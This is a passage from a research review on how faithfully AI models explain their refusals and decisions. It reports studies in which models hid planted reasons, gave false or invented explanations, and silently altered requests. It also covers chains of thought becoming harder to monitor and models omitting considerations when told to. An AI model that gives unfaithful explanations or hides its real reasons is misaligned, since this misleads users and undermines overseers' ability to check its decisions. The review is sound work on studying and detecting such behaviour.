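The injected reasoning clearly affected the lists, so a chain of thought can influence what a model produces. But overall, the models did not disclose the extreme reasons more than 90% of the time. They usually gave more respectable reasons instead, such as that Einstein overshadowed other scientists who also deserved a mention.

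This is stronger evidence than an ordinary hint test, because the reason was written in the model's own chain of thought and the question was specifically about its omission. The models could apparently still read the sentence when they answered. In one of the rare admissions, a model described its "private" reasoning and the emotional instruction in it.

The admission rates for plausible reasons may be too low. Hao and colleagues first describe asking the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but later report asking it after all 30,000 injections. If DeepSeek-R1 had listed Einstein anyway, it had no omission to explain. Excluding such cases could raise its admission rate for plausible reasons from 35.3% to as much as 63%, while its rate for extreme reasons would rise only from 5.1% to at most 7%.

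Hao and colleagues also looked at the hidden states of Qwen3-8B while it gave its false explanations. These correlated most strongly with a direction associated with sycophancy, the tendency to please the user (up to 0.56, compared with up to 0.41 for dishonesty). This suggests that the explanations follow a pattern, but does not establish that the model was trying to deceive anybody.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment that altered what models represented as the user's request. Researchers asked six reasoning models for a haiku on one topic and injected a different topic into their internal state. When the models then had to quote the request word for word, the injection changed what they quoted. A refusal message could similarly give an accurate explanation of why the model would refuse a request that the user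 never made.

Injection can show that a piece of reasoning can change a decision, but not how often such reasoning arises naturally or whether the model's usual chain of thought contains everything that matters. Outsiders also cannot run it on most commercial products. Hao and colleagues excluded closed models because those models' chains of thought are not public.

### Predicting the next decision

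Simulatability tests judge an explanation by how well it helps somebody predict what the model does next. Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the tested model's answer and a similar new question. It guesses the tested model's answer to the new question, once without the explanation and once with it. Then

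NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. Suppose a predictor knows that the system refused to draw the minister in trunks and has to guess its response to 100 similar requests. The predictor gets 70 right without the refusal message and 79 right with it. The gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 0.30. If the message had misled the predictor, so that only 64 guesses were right, NSG would be −0.20.

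Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five predictor models to guess the tested models' answers. Most questions came from real records in health and business, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign. The two records in a pair usually differed in one or two features. Using real records avoids odd combinations that an artificial edit might create, such as a medically impossible patient. Changing two features at once can also reveal whether an explanation captures how they interact.

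Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). Even the best explanations removed only about a third of the predictors' errors. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the tested models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, explanations achieved an NSG of 35.6%, while a perfect predictor could have reached 77.8%.

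Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations consistently helped the predictor more, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. This held even for Gemma 3, which does not write a separate chain of thought to consult. They take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, though they note that models may have learned facts about themselves in training.

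Models' own explanations have a real but small advantage over those from other models. For GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Across the five families, an outside model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Another capable model, shown the case and the answer, would therefore have come up with most of what these explanations conveyed. A chat model that guesses why a filter blocked a picture is in much the same position as that outside model.

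Some explanations were much worse than the average. Between 5% and 15% were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one example, a car must either stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, even though the same principle still applied.

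Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where NSG averaged 6.0%, and most useful for predicting diabetes, where it averaged 42.8%. Refusals may be closer to the dilemmas because they involve weighing harms and applying rules, but this is a guess, since the datasets did not include refusals.

Like the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, an explanation can earn a good NSG without naming the operative reason. If a filter responds to dark suits and lecterns, the explanation "I don't draw politicians" may still predict its decisions quite well. Researchers would need to test unusual cases, such as a politician in gardening clothes, to expose the difference.

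Sufficiency can also apply to the whole explanation rather than a single feature. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, ask whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the model's output. They have the model generate other inputs that fit the explanation, and use these to measure how far the explanation determines the output. For the explanation "the picture shows a public figure", these inputs might include a senator giving a speech and a statue of a president. If the system would draw both, the explanation leaves out something important.

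Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient, and that larger or more accurate models did little better. They also proved that the result can depend on which alternative inputs the test considers. The explanation "It shows a public figure" might be sufficient among beach pictures but insufficient among news photographs, so a developer who claims that its explanations are sufficient should specify the range of requests considered.

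### Why the results differ

These findings are compatible because they measure different things. NSG measures how much explanations improve predictions on average. Hint and injection tests usually check for one particular influence, and an explanation that omits it fails however informative it is otherwise. The same model could correctly report that a patient's blood sugar affected its diagnosis and still not mention that it copied a leaked answer. The findings are also consistent with the work on sufficiency, since an explanation that removes a third of a predictor's errors may be far from complete.

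The planted influences also differ from the ones that models normally have. An injected hatred of Einstein, for example, is not part of how DeepSeek-R1 usually chooses scientists. If a model bases its explanations on general knowledge of its own habits, they will be fairly accurate for ordinary medical records but inaccurate when a researcher has just given it an unusual reason. This could explain both the positive result for NSG and the negative result for injection. If this speculation is right, explanations will be less reliable for unusual refusals, which are the ones that users most need explained.

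Models also report some reasons less often than others. Developers train them not to express hatred, which may make them less likely to state a hateful reason even when it is the true one. Qwen3-235B reported 70.9% of the plausible reasons but only 17.9% of the extreme ones. The reason behind a refusal is rarely so shocking, but it may embarrass the developer, for example if a filter mistook a private citizen for a senator or a harmless word for a threat.

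How the researcher asks also matters. Mehta got 20.7% from reading the models' reasoning and 99.4% from a question that mentioned hints. Hao and colleagues asked an open question, so the model had to produce the cause itself. Naming a possible cause gets more admissions, but some may be false. If the woman asks whether the swimming trunks were the problem, the chat model may well agree, and she would learn very little from that unless it could also have disagreed.

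### Tests on refusals

Most of this work concerns questions with a fixed set of answers. Pawar and colleagues come closest to studying refusal messages, but their models rated the risk of a prompt and did not decide whether to carry it out. Mayne and colleagues list datasets closer to AI safety as future work.

The tests that do involve refusals mainly examine the chain of thought. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Qwen 3-4B, requests for music playlists, some of which broke rules on hate or harm. They inserted flawed steps halfway through its reasoning and tracked a safety signal in its hidden states. In easy cases the effect on the signal soon faded, which suggests that the written reasoning had little influence. In hard cases it lasted for several steps. Li and colleagues defined hard cases as those in which flawed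 reasoning changed the outcome, which partly explains the contrast, but the lasting change in the signal is additional evidence that the reasoning had an influence in those cases.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's hidden state at the first token of its chain of thought strongly indicated whether it would refuse, and that later deliberation had limited influence. This seems to conflict with the work of Yamaguchi and colleagues, in which the outcome often depended on which chain of thought the model happened to write. The choice of requests may explain much of the difference. A model can decide how to answer a plainly dangerous request almost immediately, but Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests with unstable outcomes for their sentence-by-sentence test. They also point out that consistent refusals don't prove an early decision, since a model could deliberate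 every time and reach the same conclusion.

None of these experiments tests whether the refusal message a user receives names the operative reason. For typed requests, the test would not be difficult. The minister example needs 400 requests and someone to classify the messages, and anyone with ordinary access to a product could run it. Photographs are harder to test because it is difficult to change one thing in a picture without changing others.

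### The chain of thought as evidence for developers

Developers use the chain of thought to look for misconduct, but they do not treat it as a reliable record of how a model decides. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. In its safety document for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic stated that it lacked viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning was faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* quotes that statement as a reason for developing NSG.

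OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that this evidence has become weaker in its newest flagship model. OpenAI measures monitorability, or how well a second model can work out what the first one did by reading its text. In some of the tests, OpenAI plants an influence, such as a hint, and asks the second model whether it affected the first model's answer. When it could read only the chain of thought, the second model did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning.

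Much of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but not in every test. In one set of health questions that included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave a rationale that appeared independent of it. This is the failure to worry about in a refusal, because a reader who sees a complete, sensible argument has no reason to look for another cause.

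In the same test, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than those of its predecessor did, and OpenAI considers this an improvement in faithfulness. The text a user reads can therefore become more informative while the hidden reasoning becomes less so. A developer would have to test refusal messages separately rather than infer their quality from that of the chain of thought.

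OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model concludes that the company needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. The system card mentions "confessions", in which a model reports its own misconduct, and monitoring hidden states. OpenAI also commits not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour generalises.

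Some outside experts doubt that the industry will keep models' reasoning readable. Fortune (2026) reports their concern about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more processing without writing it down. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

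## Explanations that depend on what is in an image

An explanation of a refusal can fail in more ways when the request includes a photograph. A patch of pixels may cause the refusal even though neither the user nor the system mentions it. The system may also misread the photograph, or refuse because of the text alone but cite the photograph as the reason.

### Misreading, misdescribing and misattributing

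Suppose the woman uploads a photograph of her brother, who is 24 but looks younger, and asks the system to put a birthday cake in his hands. It refuses "because the photo shows a minor". If some component classified him as 15, that was a perception error. The message is then false but could still be faithful, as in the case of the plumber whom a filter misidentified as a minister.

Alternatively, every component may have classified him as an adult, and the chat model may have written "minor" because blocked photographs of young people often come with that reason. The description would then be false even though no component misperceived his age, and it would be unfaithful because nothing in the system had classified him as a minor. A true description can also be unfaithful, for instance if he were 15 but a logo on his shirt had triggered the block.

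Perception errors are common when a picture contradicts what a model has learned to expect. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a three-legged chicken, mostly with counting questions. The models scored 100% on unaltered pictures but 17.05% on the altered ones, where about three-quarters of their answers matched the familiar version. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, so the surroundings affected the models' answers about the object. Similarly, a playground behind the brother could make a system underestimate his age.

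Models also give answers that contradict pictures they read accurately. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, asked models what share of an object's pixels must be a given colour before the object counts as that colour. They then showed the models line drawings with a known share coloured in. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a usual colour. In one response it set a threshold of 50%, described the apple as mostly white, and answered "red".

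When Nemitz and colleagues separately asked the models for the coloured share, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 were nearly right, so poor perception doesn't explain their rule violations. GPT-5 and two smaller models overestimated the share, which may explain some of their violations. With the amount of colour matched, all five models followed their rules 5 to 32 percentage points less often for objects with a usual colour than for plain shapes.

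People did not show that difference, though they weren't very accurate about their own rules either. Those who stated a threshold first gave 60% on average but switched at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency to overestimate coverage, but the earlier research they cite found overestimates of only 10% to 20%.

A model may hardly need an image to answer a question about it. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that models asked about an image they had not received would describe one that supported their answer. Their reasoning looked no different from reasoning about a real image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of questions, a figure that overstates what any single model could do. Providing the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points, depending on the subject.

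*Mirage Probes* (2026) detects this behaviour by comparing a model's responses with and without the image. If the woman sent her request again with a blank picture and the system still replied that the photo showed a minor, that would show it can give that reason without the photo of her brother. It might still have used his face the first time, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about the original refusal.

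### Cues planted in the text and in the picture

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested whether models mention misleading cues in pictures as readily as misleading cues in text. They used 100 questions that ask which of two objects, each marked by a coloured box, is closer to the camera. They added three kinds of cue to each medium.

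| Kind of cue | In the text | In the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | A sentence stating which answer the writer favours | A hint written on the picture |
| Marking | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Position | The order of the options | The left-right arrangement of the objects |

Each question had one version in which the cue favoured the right answer and one in which it favoured the wrong answer. The effect of a cue is

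accuracy gap = accuracy with helpful cue − accuracy with misleading cue

Six of the 12 models were ordinary, two had learned to reason by imitating written examples, and four, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Balasubramanian and colleagues selected the cues that had a statistically significant effect, and the questions that a model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or did not mention it. Only reasoning that relied on the cue counted as faithful.

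The eight models without reinforcement learning almost never mentioned relying on a cue, however large its effect. The other four mentioned it much more often, but less often for cues in pictures than for cues in text. They mentioned explicit hints most often, and almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the left-right arrangement. Showing the models 25 examples in which the cue always gave the right answer did not make them mention it more often.

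Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested two clues that nobody had planted. The first is the scenery in pictures of birds, which usually matches the bird, such as water behind a waterbird, but sometimes doesn't. The second is gender in pictures of celebrities. Models judge whether the celebrity's hair is blond, which is more common among the women in that set. The table shows five of the 12 models. "Typical" pictures are those in which the clue points to the right answer.

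| Model | Birds: accuracy, typical | Birds: accuracy, atypical | Admitted using scenery | Hair: accuracy, typical | Hair: accuracy, atypical | Admitted using gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2V 11B | 97% | 49% | 41% | 94% | 88% | 0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% | 36% | 94% | 94% | 87% | 0% |
| QVQ-72B | 96% | 62% | 88% | 93% | 85% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 85% | 87% | 93% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 70% | 92% | 87% | 0% |

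Llama and LLaVA-CoT often reported using the scenery, though they almost never reported using the planted cues. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, although the researchers have no theory of why. This fits the finding that reasoning models were more likely to report a respectable reason for leaving out Einstein than a hateful one. If a system refused to edit images of women more often than images of men in the same clothes, its messages would probably not mention gender.

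The contrast between birds and hair is less clear than it seems. Gender changed accuracy by at most 10 points, so it probably decided few of the answers about hair, and a faithful explanation of the others should not cite it. The pictures also don't come in matched pairs, so nobody can tell which answers gender changed.

In some responses, the reasoning supported one answer but the model gave the other, which Balasubramanian and colleagues call "inconsistent" reasoning. For example, one model observed that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Inconsistent reasoning was more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer, so it may be a sign that something unmentioned affected the decision. But it was less common with cues in pictures, which models were also less likely to mention.

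### A text hint can hide an image cue

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, revisited these results on four newer or comparable open models, scoring mentions of text and image cues separately. They started with 50 pictures of coloured polygons for which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had named the right colour without a cue. They then added marks endorsing a wrong answer to each picture, and in a further version also added a misleading text hint.

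With the marks alone, the model gave the endorsed answer for 44 pictures and mentioned no cue in 40 of those responses. With both cues, it gave the endorsed answer for 49 pictures and mentioned no cue in 6. It mentioned only the text hint in 35 of the 49 and the marks in 8, so the large improvement in a simple count of mentions came mostly from the text hint. The model may not have recognised the marks, or it may have recognised them without reporting them; Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not test which.

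Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an omission may make an explanation incomplete without making it false. But an incomplete refusal message can still mislead the user.

The newer results also show that how often a model mentions image cues can vary. InternVL3.5-8B mentioned the marks in 27 of the 31 polygon responses that followed them, but in none of the 12 such responses about recoloured photographs. Results from small runs on commercial models varied just as much. With both cues present, GPT-6 Luna followed them on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned either. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned a cue every time. The two models were given different tasks, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

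Asking for more disclosure did not reliably improve decisions. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, silent errors on 40 polygon pictures fell from 6 to 0, but the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer for 39 of the pictures.

### Measuring the share of the image and the text

Researchers with access to a model can estimate how much each input contributed to an output without planting anything. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, divide a picture into patches and treat patches and pieces of text as players in a cooperative game. A player's Shapley value φ is its average effect on the output's probability across the possible combinations of the other players. The text share is then

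text share = Σ|φ| for text / (Σ|φ| for text + Σ|φ| for image)

In four models with 7 billion parameters each, the text share (the proportion of the input's influence that came from text rather than the picture) was between 85% and 97% for answers to one set of questions about pictures. It fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models generated explanations, and fell further when the explanation came before the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model that made little use of the picture to answer should use it more to explain. Part of the reason may simply be that a model can hardly describe a picture without using it.

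The study also compares which image patches and words mattered to the answer with which ones mattered to the explanation, and scores the match from −1 (opposite patterns) to 1 (identical patterns). On a set of multiple-choice tasks, three of the four models scored below zero, while the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, scored above zero.

The method assumes that a model responds sensibly to inputs with pieces missing, although a photograph with half its patches removed is unlike most of what the model trained on. Parcalabescu and Frank also chose the patch size so that the number of patches would match the length of the text, usually 36 per picture. They add absolute values, so a patch that pushed against the answer counts as much as one that pushed towards it.

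Other definitions give very different shares. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) puts the text share at only about 55% on two common sets of questions about pictures. Some of the models it tested were different, but the gap is large enough that the method probably matters a good deal.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a simpler calculation to set the overall balance. If D is the drop in the log-probability of the output when part of the input is masked, the image's contribution is

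image contribution = ½ [D(image) + D(both) − D(text)]

Suppose that masking the brother's photograph lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 2, masking the woman's words lowers it by 1, and masking both lowers it by 5. The image contributes 3 and the text 2, so the image's share is 60%. That share would show that the photograph mattered, but not whether the system had responded to his face or to the playground.

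### Removing one thing from a photograph

Researchers have to change a picture to find out which part of it affected a model's answer. Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, had an image editor remove one object from each picture and asked eight open models the same question before and after. They measured how much each model's answer probabilities shifted and correlated this with whether the explanation mentioned the object. A correlation of 1 would mean that mentions tracked the object's influence perfectly.

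The average correlations on two datasets were weak in both orders, at 0.303 and 0.264 when the model answered first and explained afterwards, and 0.200 and 0.129 when it reasoned first. The higher correlations for explanations written afterwards are surprising, because those explanations cannot have influenced the answer. One possible reason is that reasoning written before an answer describes much of the scene, while an explanation written afterwards focuses on details that support the answer.

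The editing itself also changed some answers. Menzat and colleagues told the image editor to reproduce 500 pictures without removing anything. When one model answered first, its answer still changed for 3.6% of the pictures, compared with 9.4% when an object was removed. When the model reasoned first, the figures were 8.0% and 13.8%. The objects therefore mattered on average, but the editing may be the reason an answer changed for a single picture.

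### Testing a refusal "because the photo shows a minor"

Suppose the photograph shows the brother standing in a playground in a football shirt and shorts, with the words "My baby brother" on the border. A tester could make the following changes one at a time and send each version many times.

| Change | If refusals mostly stop | If refusals continue |
|---|---|---|
| None, but the editor reproduces the photograph | Editing alone affects the decision, so the other results are unreliable | Editing alone is probably not the cause of any later change |
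| Grey hair and wrinkles | His apparent age was necessary, so the message is probably faithful, though false | Other features were enough, or his age played no part |
| A suit instead of the shirt and shorts | The clothing mattered, either as a sign of youth or because it showed skin | The refusal did not require that clothing |
| An office instead of the playground | The playground mattered, either directly or by making him look younger | The refusal did not require the playground |
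| "My brother" as the caption | The word "baby" mattered, perhaps because the system took it literally | The refusal did not require that word |

Two of these results need a further test. If the suit ends the refusals, the tester can try a school tracksuit that covers his arms and legs. If the model still refuses, that would suggest it was reacting to youthful clothing, while a completed edit would suggest it was reacting to bare skin, which the message did not mention.

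If the office setting ends the refusals, the tester can ask the system in a new conversation how old the man looks in each version, much as Nemitz and colleagues asked about colour. An estimate that rises from 15 in the playground to 24 in the office suggests that the playground led the system to misjudge his age, and that the message accurately reported that judgment. An estimate of 24 in both settings suggests that the playground triggered the refusal in some other way and that the message is unfaithful. This check works only if the component that estimates his age is also the one that refused.

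If no single change ends the refusals, several cues may each be enough to cause one, as with the name and the trunks for System C. The tester should then start from a photograph of a man of about 60 in a suit in an office, with a plain caption, and add each cue on its own. If "My baby brother" alone produces a refusal that cites a minor, the system probably took the reason from the caption.

A tester could also check the rule by varying the brother's apparent age in steps from 12 to 40 and recording whether the system refuses at each step. If the refusals stop only when the system's own estimate of his age reaches 25, the system is allowing a margin for error. That may be a sensible precaution, but the accurate message would then be that the photo might show a minor.

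## What users are told, and how they take it

Even if a developer ran all these tests and learned exactly why its system refused the brother's photograph, it would have to decide how much to tell the user. Developers make part of this decision in advance, in the rules they write for their models and the policies they publish for customers.

### What OpenAI asks its models to disclose

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version commits OpenAI to being transparent with users of ChatGPT and its other consumer products about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, mainly by publishing the Spec. It also promises further transparency when local laws, system messages or other factors significantly change a model's behaviour. System messages are instructions that OpenAI adds to a conversation, and users may not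 know about them. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does this because it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape.

This promise is about rules in general, so the woman with the beach photograph could read the whole Spec and still not know which rule had blocked her request for a sunset. The promise also does not bind other companies that build products on OpenAI's models, though OpenAI encourages them to follow it.

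A more specific rule applies when a model can't follow an instruction. It should say so explicitly, then do whatever else the user asked for, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. If the woman asks for a sunset and the removal of a dog that isn't in the photograph, the model should change the sky and tell her that it can't remove the dog. The unified models that Shi and colleagues tested almost never reported that an edit was impossible.

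The instruction comes with a caveat about privileged information, so a model may sometimes have to withhold part of the reason. OpenAI also hides its models' chains of thought from users, except perhaps in summary. It says it does this because the chains may contain content that breaks its policies and because competitors could benefit from them. Users therefore can't read the text that might explain why a reasoning model refused.

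OpenAI also lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of three goals for its models. A refusal message would probably leave this reason out, so users could read only about the danger to other people even when a rule exists mainly to protect the company.

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that one part of the document was meant to cover every reason for its models to refuse. If it did, outsiders could treat any stated reason missing from the Spec as a mistake of some kind. But OpenAI concedes that the public version may omit details and that its models don't yet fully follow it. The Spec is also about models and describes monitoring as a separate part of OpenAI's safety work, so a filter may block content for a reason the Spec doesn't list.

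OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two changes relevant to refusals. In September 2025, the company moved to "safe completion", where the model gives whatever safe help it can, and predicted that the model's responses about safety limits would become more transparent. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

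### The policies that refusal messages cite

A refusal that cites "our content policy" is more useful if the user can look the policy up. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined what users were told about moderation by 14 web tools for generating text and pictures, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney, all from companies headquartered in the United States. They saved 51 web pages in September and December 2024 and found moderation rules on 44. At least two people coded each document.

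| What the policies contain | Tools, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Rules on what the tool may generate | 13 |
| Rules on what users may enter | 10 |
| Mention of automated detection | 7 |
| Mention of human review | 5 |
| Statement that users are liable for what they enter and generate | 12 |
| A way to report bad output, apart from copyright complaints | 5 |
| A clear way to appeal, apart from legal disputes | 5 |

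Of the 14 tools, only CivitAI gathered all its rules on forbidden content in one place. The other 13 scattered theirs across terms of service, usage policies and help pages, so when one of their messages cited "our content policy", the user usually had no single document to open. Even checking whether the cited rule exists, the second of the four questions about a refusal message, is therefore rather laborious.

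Gao and colleagues also found that the policies gave no clear account of why the tools moderate content, beyond general statements about safety and responsible development. Many of the policies were vague about how the tools do this, too. For Firefly, for example, Adobe referred in one place to the use of "available technologies, vendors, or processes".

The five tools with a clear appeal mostly offered it to people who had lost access to their accounts. Someone with a blocked prompt or a removed picture generally had nowhere to go, and only three tools mentioned feedback about such decisions. DreamStudio's advice to users unhappy with a blurred image was to try again with a different prompt. (Whether the law requires more is a separate matter.)

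Twelve tools had policies that made users responsible for the output as well as the input, which is awkward for image generators. If the image model shortened the father's swimming trunks while repainting the sky, his daughter would be responsible under such a policy for a picture she neither asked for nor saw.

Gao and colleagues searched for the pages by hand and may have missed some. The policies are also two years old, and developers revise them often.

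### Withholding, inventing and altering

Suppose the swimming trunks caused the refusal of the beach photograph and the chat model has been given that information. It could still fail to pass it on in several ways:

- It withholds the reason: "I can't help with this edit."
- It gives a false reason: "The photograph shows a public figure."
- It claims to be unable: "I don't have a tool for editing photographs."
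- It alters the request silently, and returns a sunset with her father in a shirt.

The woman loses least from the first, because she knows that she hasn't received a reason and can ask for one or experiment. The false reason leads her to crop her father's face. The claim of inability may make her give up on the product, since rewording wouldn't help if the tool didn't exist. She may not notice the shirt until she has printed the picture, and a developer that counts only refusal messages won't count her case.

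A refusal such as "I can't help with this edit" is ambiguous without being false, because people say "can't" about things they are forbidden or unwilling to do as well as things they are unable to do. "I'm not allowed to make this edit" would be just as short and would tell the user more.

Withholding the reason for a refusal can be defensible, because telling users exactly which feature triggered a filter for sexual content, for example, would help people evade it. But a developer can be open about withholding it, with a message such as "A safety check blocked this picture, and we don't disclose the details." This message is true and doesn't mislead users into fixing the wrong thing.

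Models differ greatly in how readily they withhold their reasoning. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models from different developers 100 requests each, pressing them to reveal the reasoning behind their answers. GPT-5 answered but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of them. The other five models never did this in their 500 combined responses. The models classified one another's responses without being told which model had written them.

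Jalal-Kamali derived the category from GPT-5's responses to the first 20 requests, so GPT-5's score of 99 partly reflects how he defined it. That doesn't as easily explain why the other models had no cases. OpenAI's policy of hiding chains of thought may be the cause, but the experiment can't establish that. GPT-5 answered these requests, and it might behave differently when it refuses.

Jalal-Kamali points out that a faithfulness test cannot score a model's reasoning if the model withholds it. A developer could therefore improve the measured faithfulness of its refusal messages by giving reasons only in easy cases. Any faithfulness figure should come with the share of refusals that included a reason.

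Models will also leave considerations out when told to. In another 100 requests, Jalal-Kamali told the models to keep ethical considerations out of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 openly resisted 25 times, either objecting while it complied or rejecting the instruction. GPT-5 resisted 21 times, Gemini 2.5 Pro once, and the other three models never. A company that builds a product on one of those three could probably have it omit an embarrassing consideration from what it tells users, though Jalal-Kamali did not test refusal messages.

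### Where the message puts the responsibility

The stated reason also indicates to users whose fault the refusal is. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew on research on how people turn one another down and sorted the refusals of 16 models by the kind of reason given. Some of the 16 are the same model with and without a chain of thought. Each model received the same 200 harmful text requests, for 3,200 responses in total.

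The models carried out the request at least in part in 21% of cases, and a safety filter blocked another 2% before the model could respond. In the remaining 77%, the model wrote its own refusal. The shares in the table come from Li and colleagues, while the examples apply their categories to the beach photograph.

| Kind of reason | Share of refusals | Example | Who or what is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
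| Ethics | 70% | "Editing this picture would violate his privacy." | The user, for asking |
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." | Nobody in particular |
| Policy | 6% | "My guidelines don't allow edits like this." | Whoever wrote the rules |
| Capacity | 1% | "I don't have a tool for editing photographs." | The system and its limits |

Policy and ethical explanations for a refusal overlap in practice, since developers write many of their policies for ethical reasons. Li and colleagues separate them because citing guidelines attributes the limit to somebody else's decision, while calling the request harmful presents the judgement as the model's own and blames the user.

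Whether a model gives a policy reason or an ethical reason for refusing also matters for accountability. A policy reason points, however vaguely, to an organisation that made a rule and could change it, while an ethical reason draws attention away from the developer. An ethical reason is also closer to a justification than to an explanation, because the request might well be harmful whatever made the model refuse it.

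The 70% is a share of messages, not of refusals with an ethical cause, because Li and colleagues classified the wording and did not test what had produced the refusals. The refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon would count as an ethical refusal, although the phrase "blow up" probably triggered it.

All 200 requests in the study were harmful, so an ethical objection to them was usually fair. But if a model gives the same objection when it refuses a harmless request, it accuses an innocent person. It would tell the woman that a sunset in her holiday picture violates her father's privacy, and she might reasonably take offence. The study can't show how often this happens because it included no harmless requests.

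Models varied a good deal in how they explained refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. When Qwen3-32B wrote a chain of thought first, the share of its refusals without a reason fell from 18% to 9%, and the share with ethical reasons rose from 75% to 83%. The other models that Li and colleagues tested with and without a chain of thought showed no consistent pattern.

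Refusals have also become less apologetic. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in no more than 4%. About 90% of all the refusals were explicit, and none was hedged. In the other 10%, the user had to infer the refusal from a change of subject or a substitute answer. Some of these may be silent alterations, but the study doesn't count those separately.

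In 55% of refusals, the model proposed another topic or a safer request, and in 39% it provided a substitute. But about 40% of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm included a negative judgement of the request, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Two models responded to requests about violent or sexual crimes by suggesting professional help for urges the user had not mentioned. Li and colleagues count this as sympathetic in form, but observe that it implies something is wrong with the user.

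The figures for each kind of reason are fairly reliable. Two researchers independently coded 100 responses and agreed on every one, and GPT-5.5, which classified the full set, matched their final decision on the reason in 72 of 77 refusals. It is less certain that the figures apply to image products, where filters may account for many more of the refusals. Filters stopped only 2% of these text requests, and Li and colleagues left those cases out.

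### False statements that come from training

A chat model that doesn't know why a filter was triggered may give a false explanation. Training can also lead a model to make false statements about things it has accurate information on. Politically censored models are the clearest example. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied open models that Chinese developers trained to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs.

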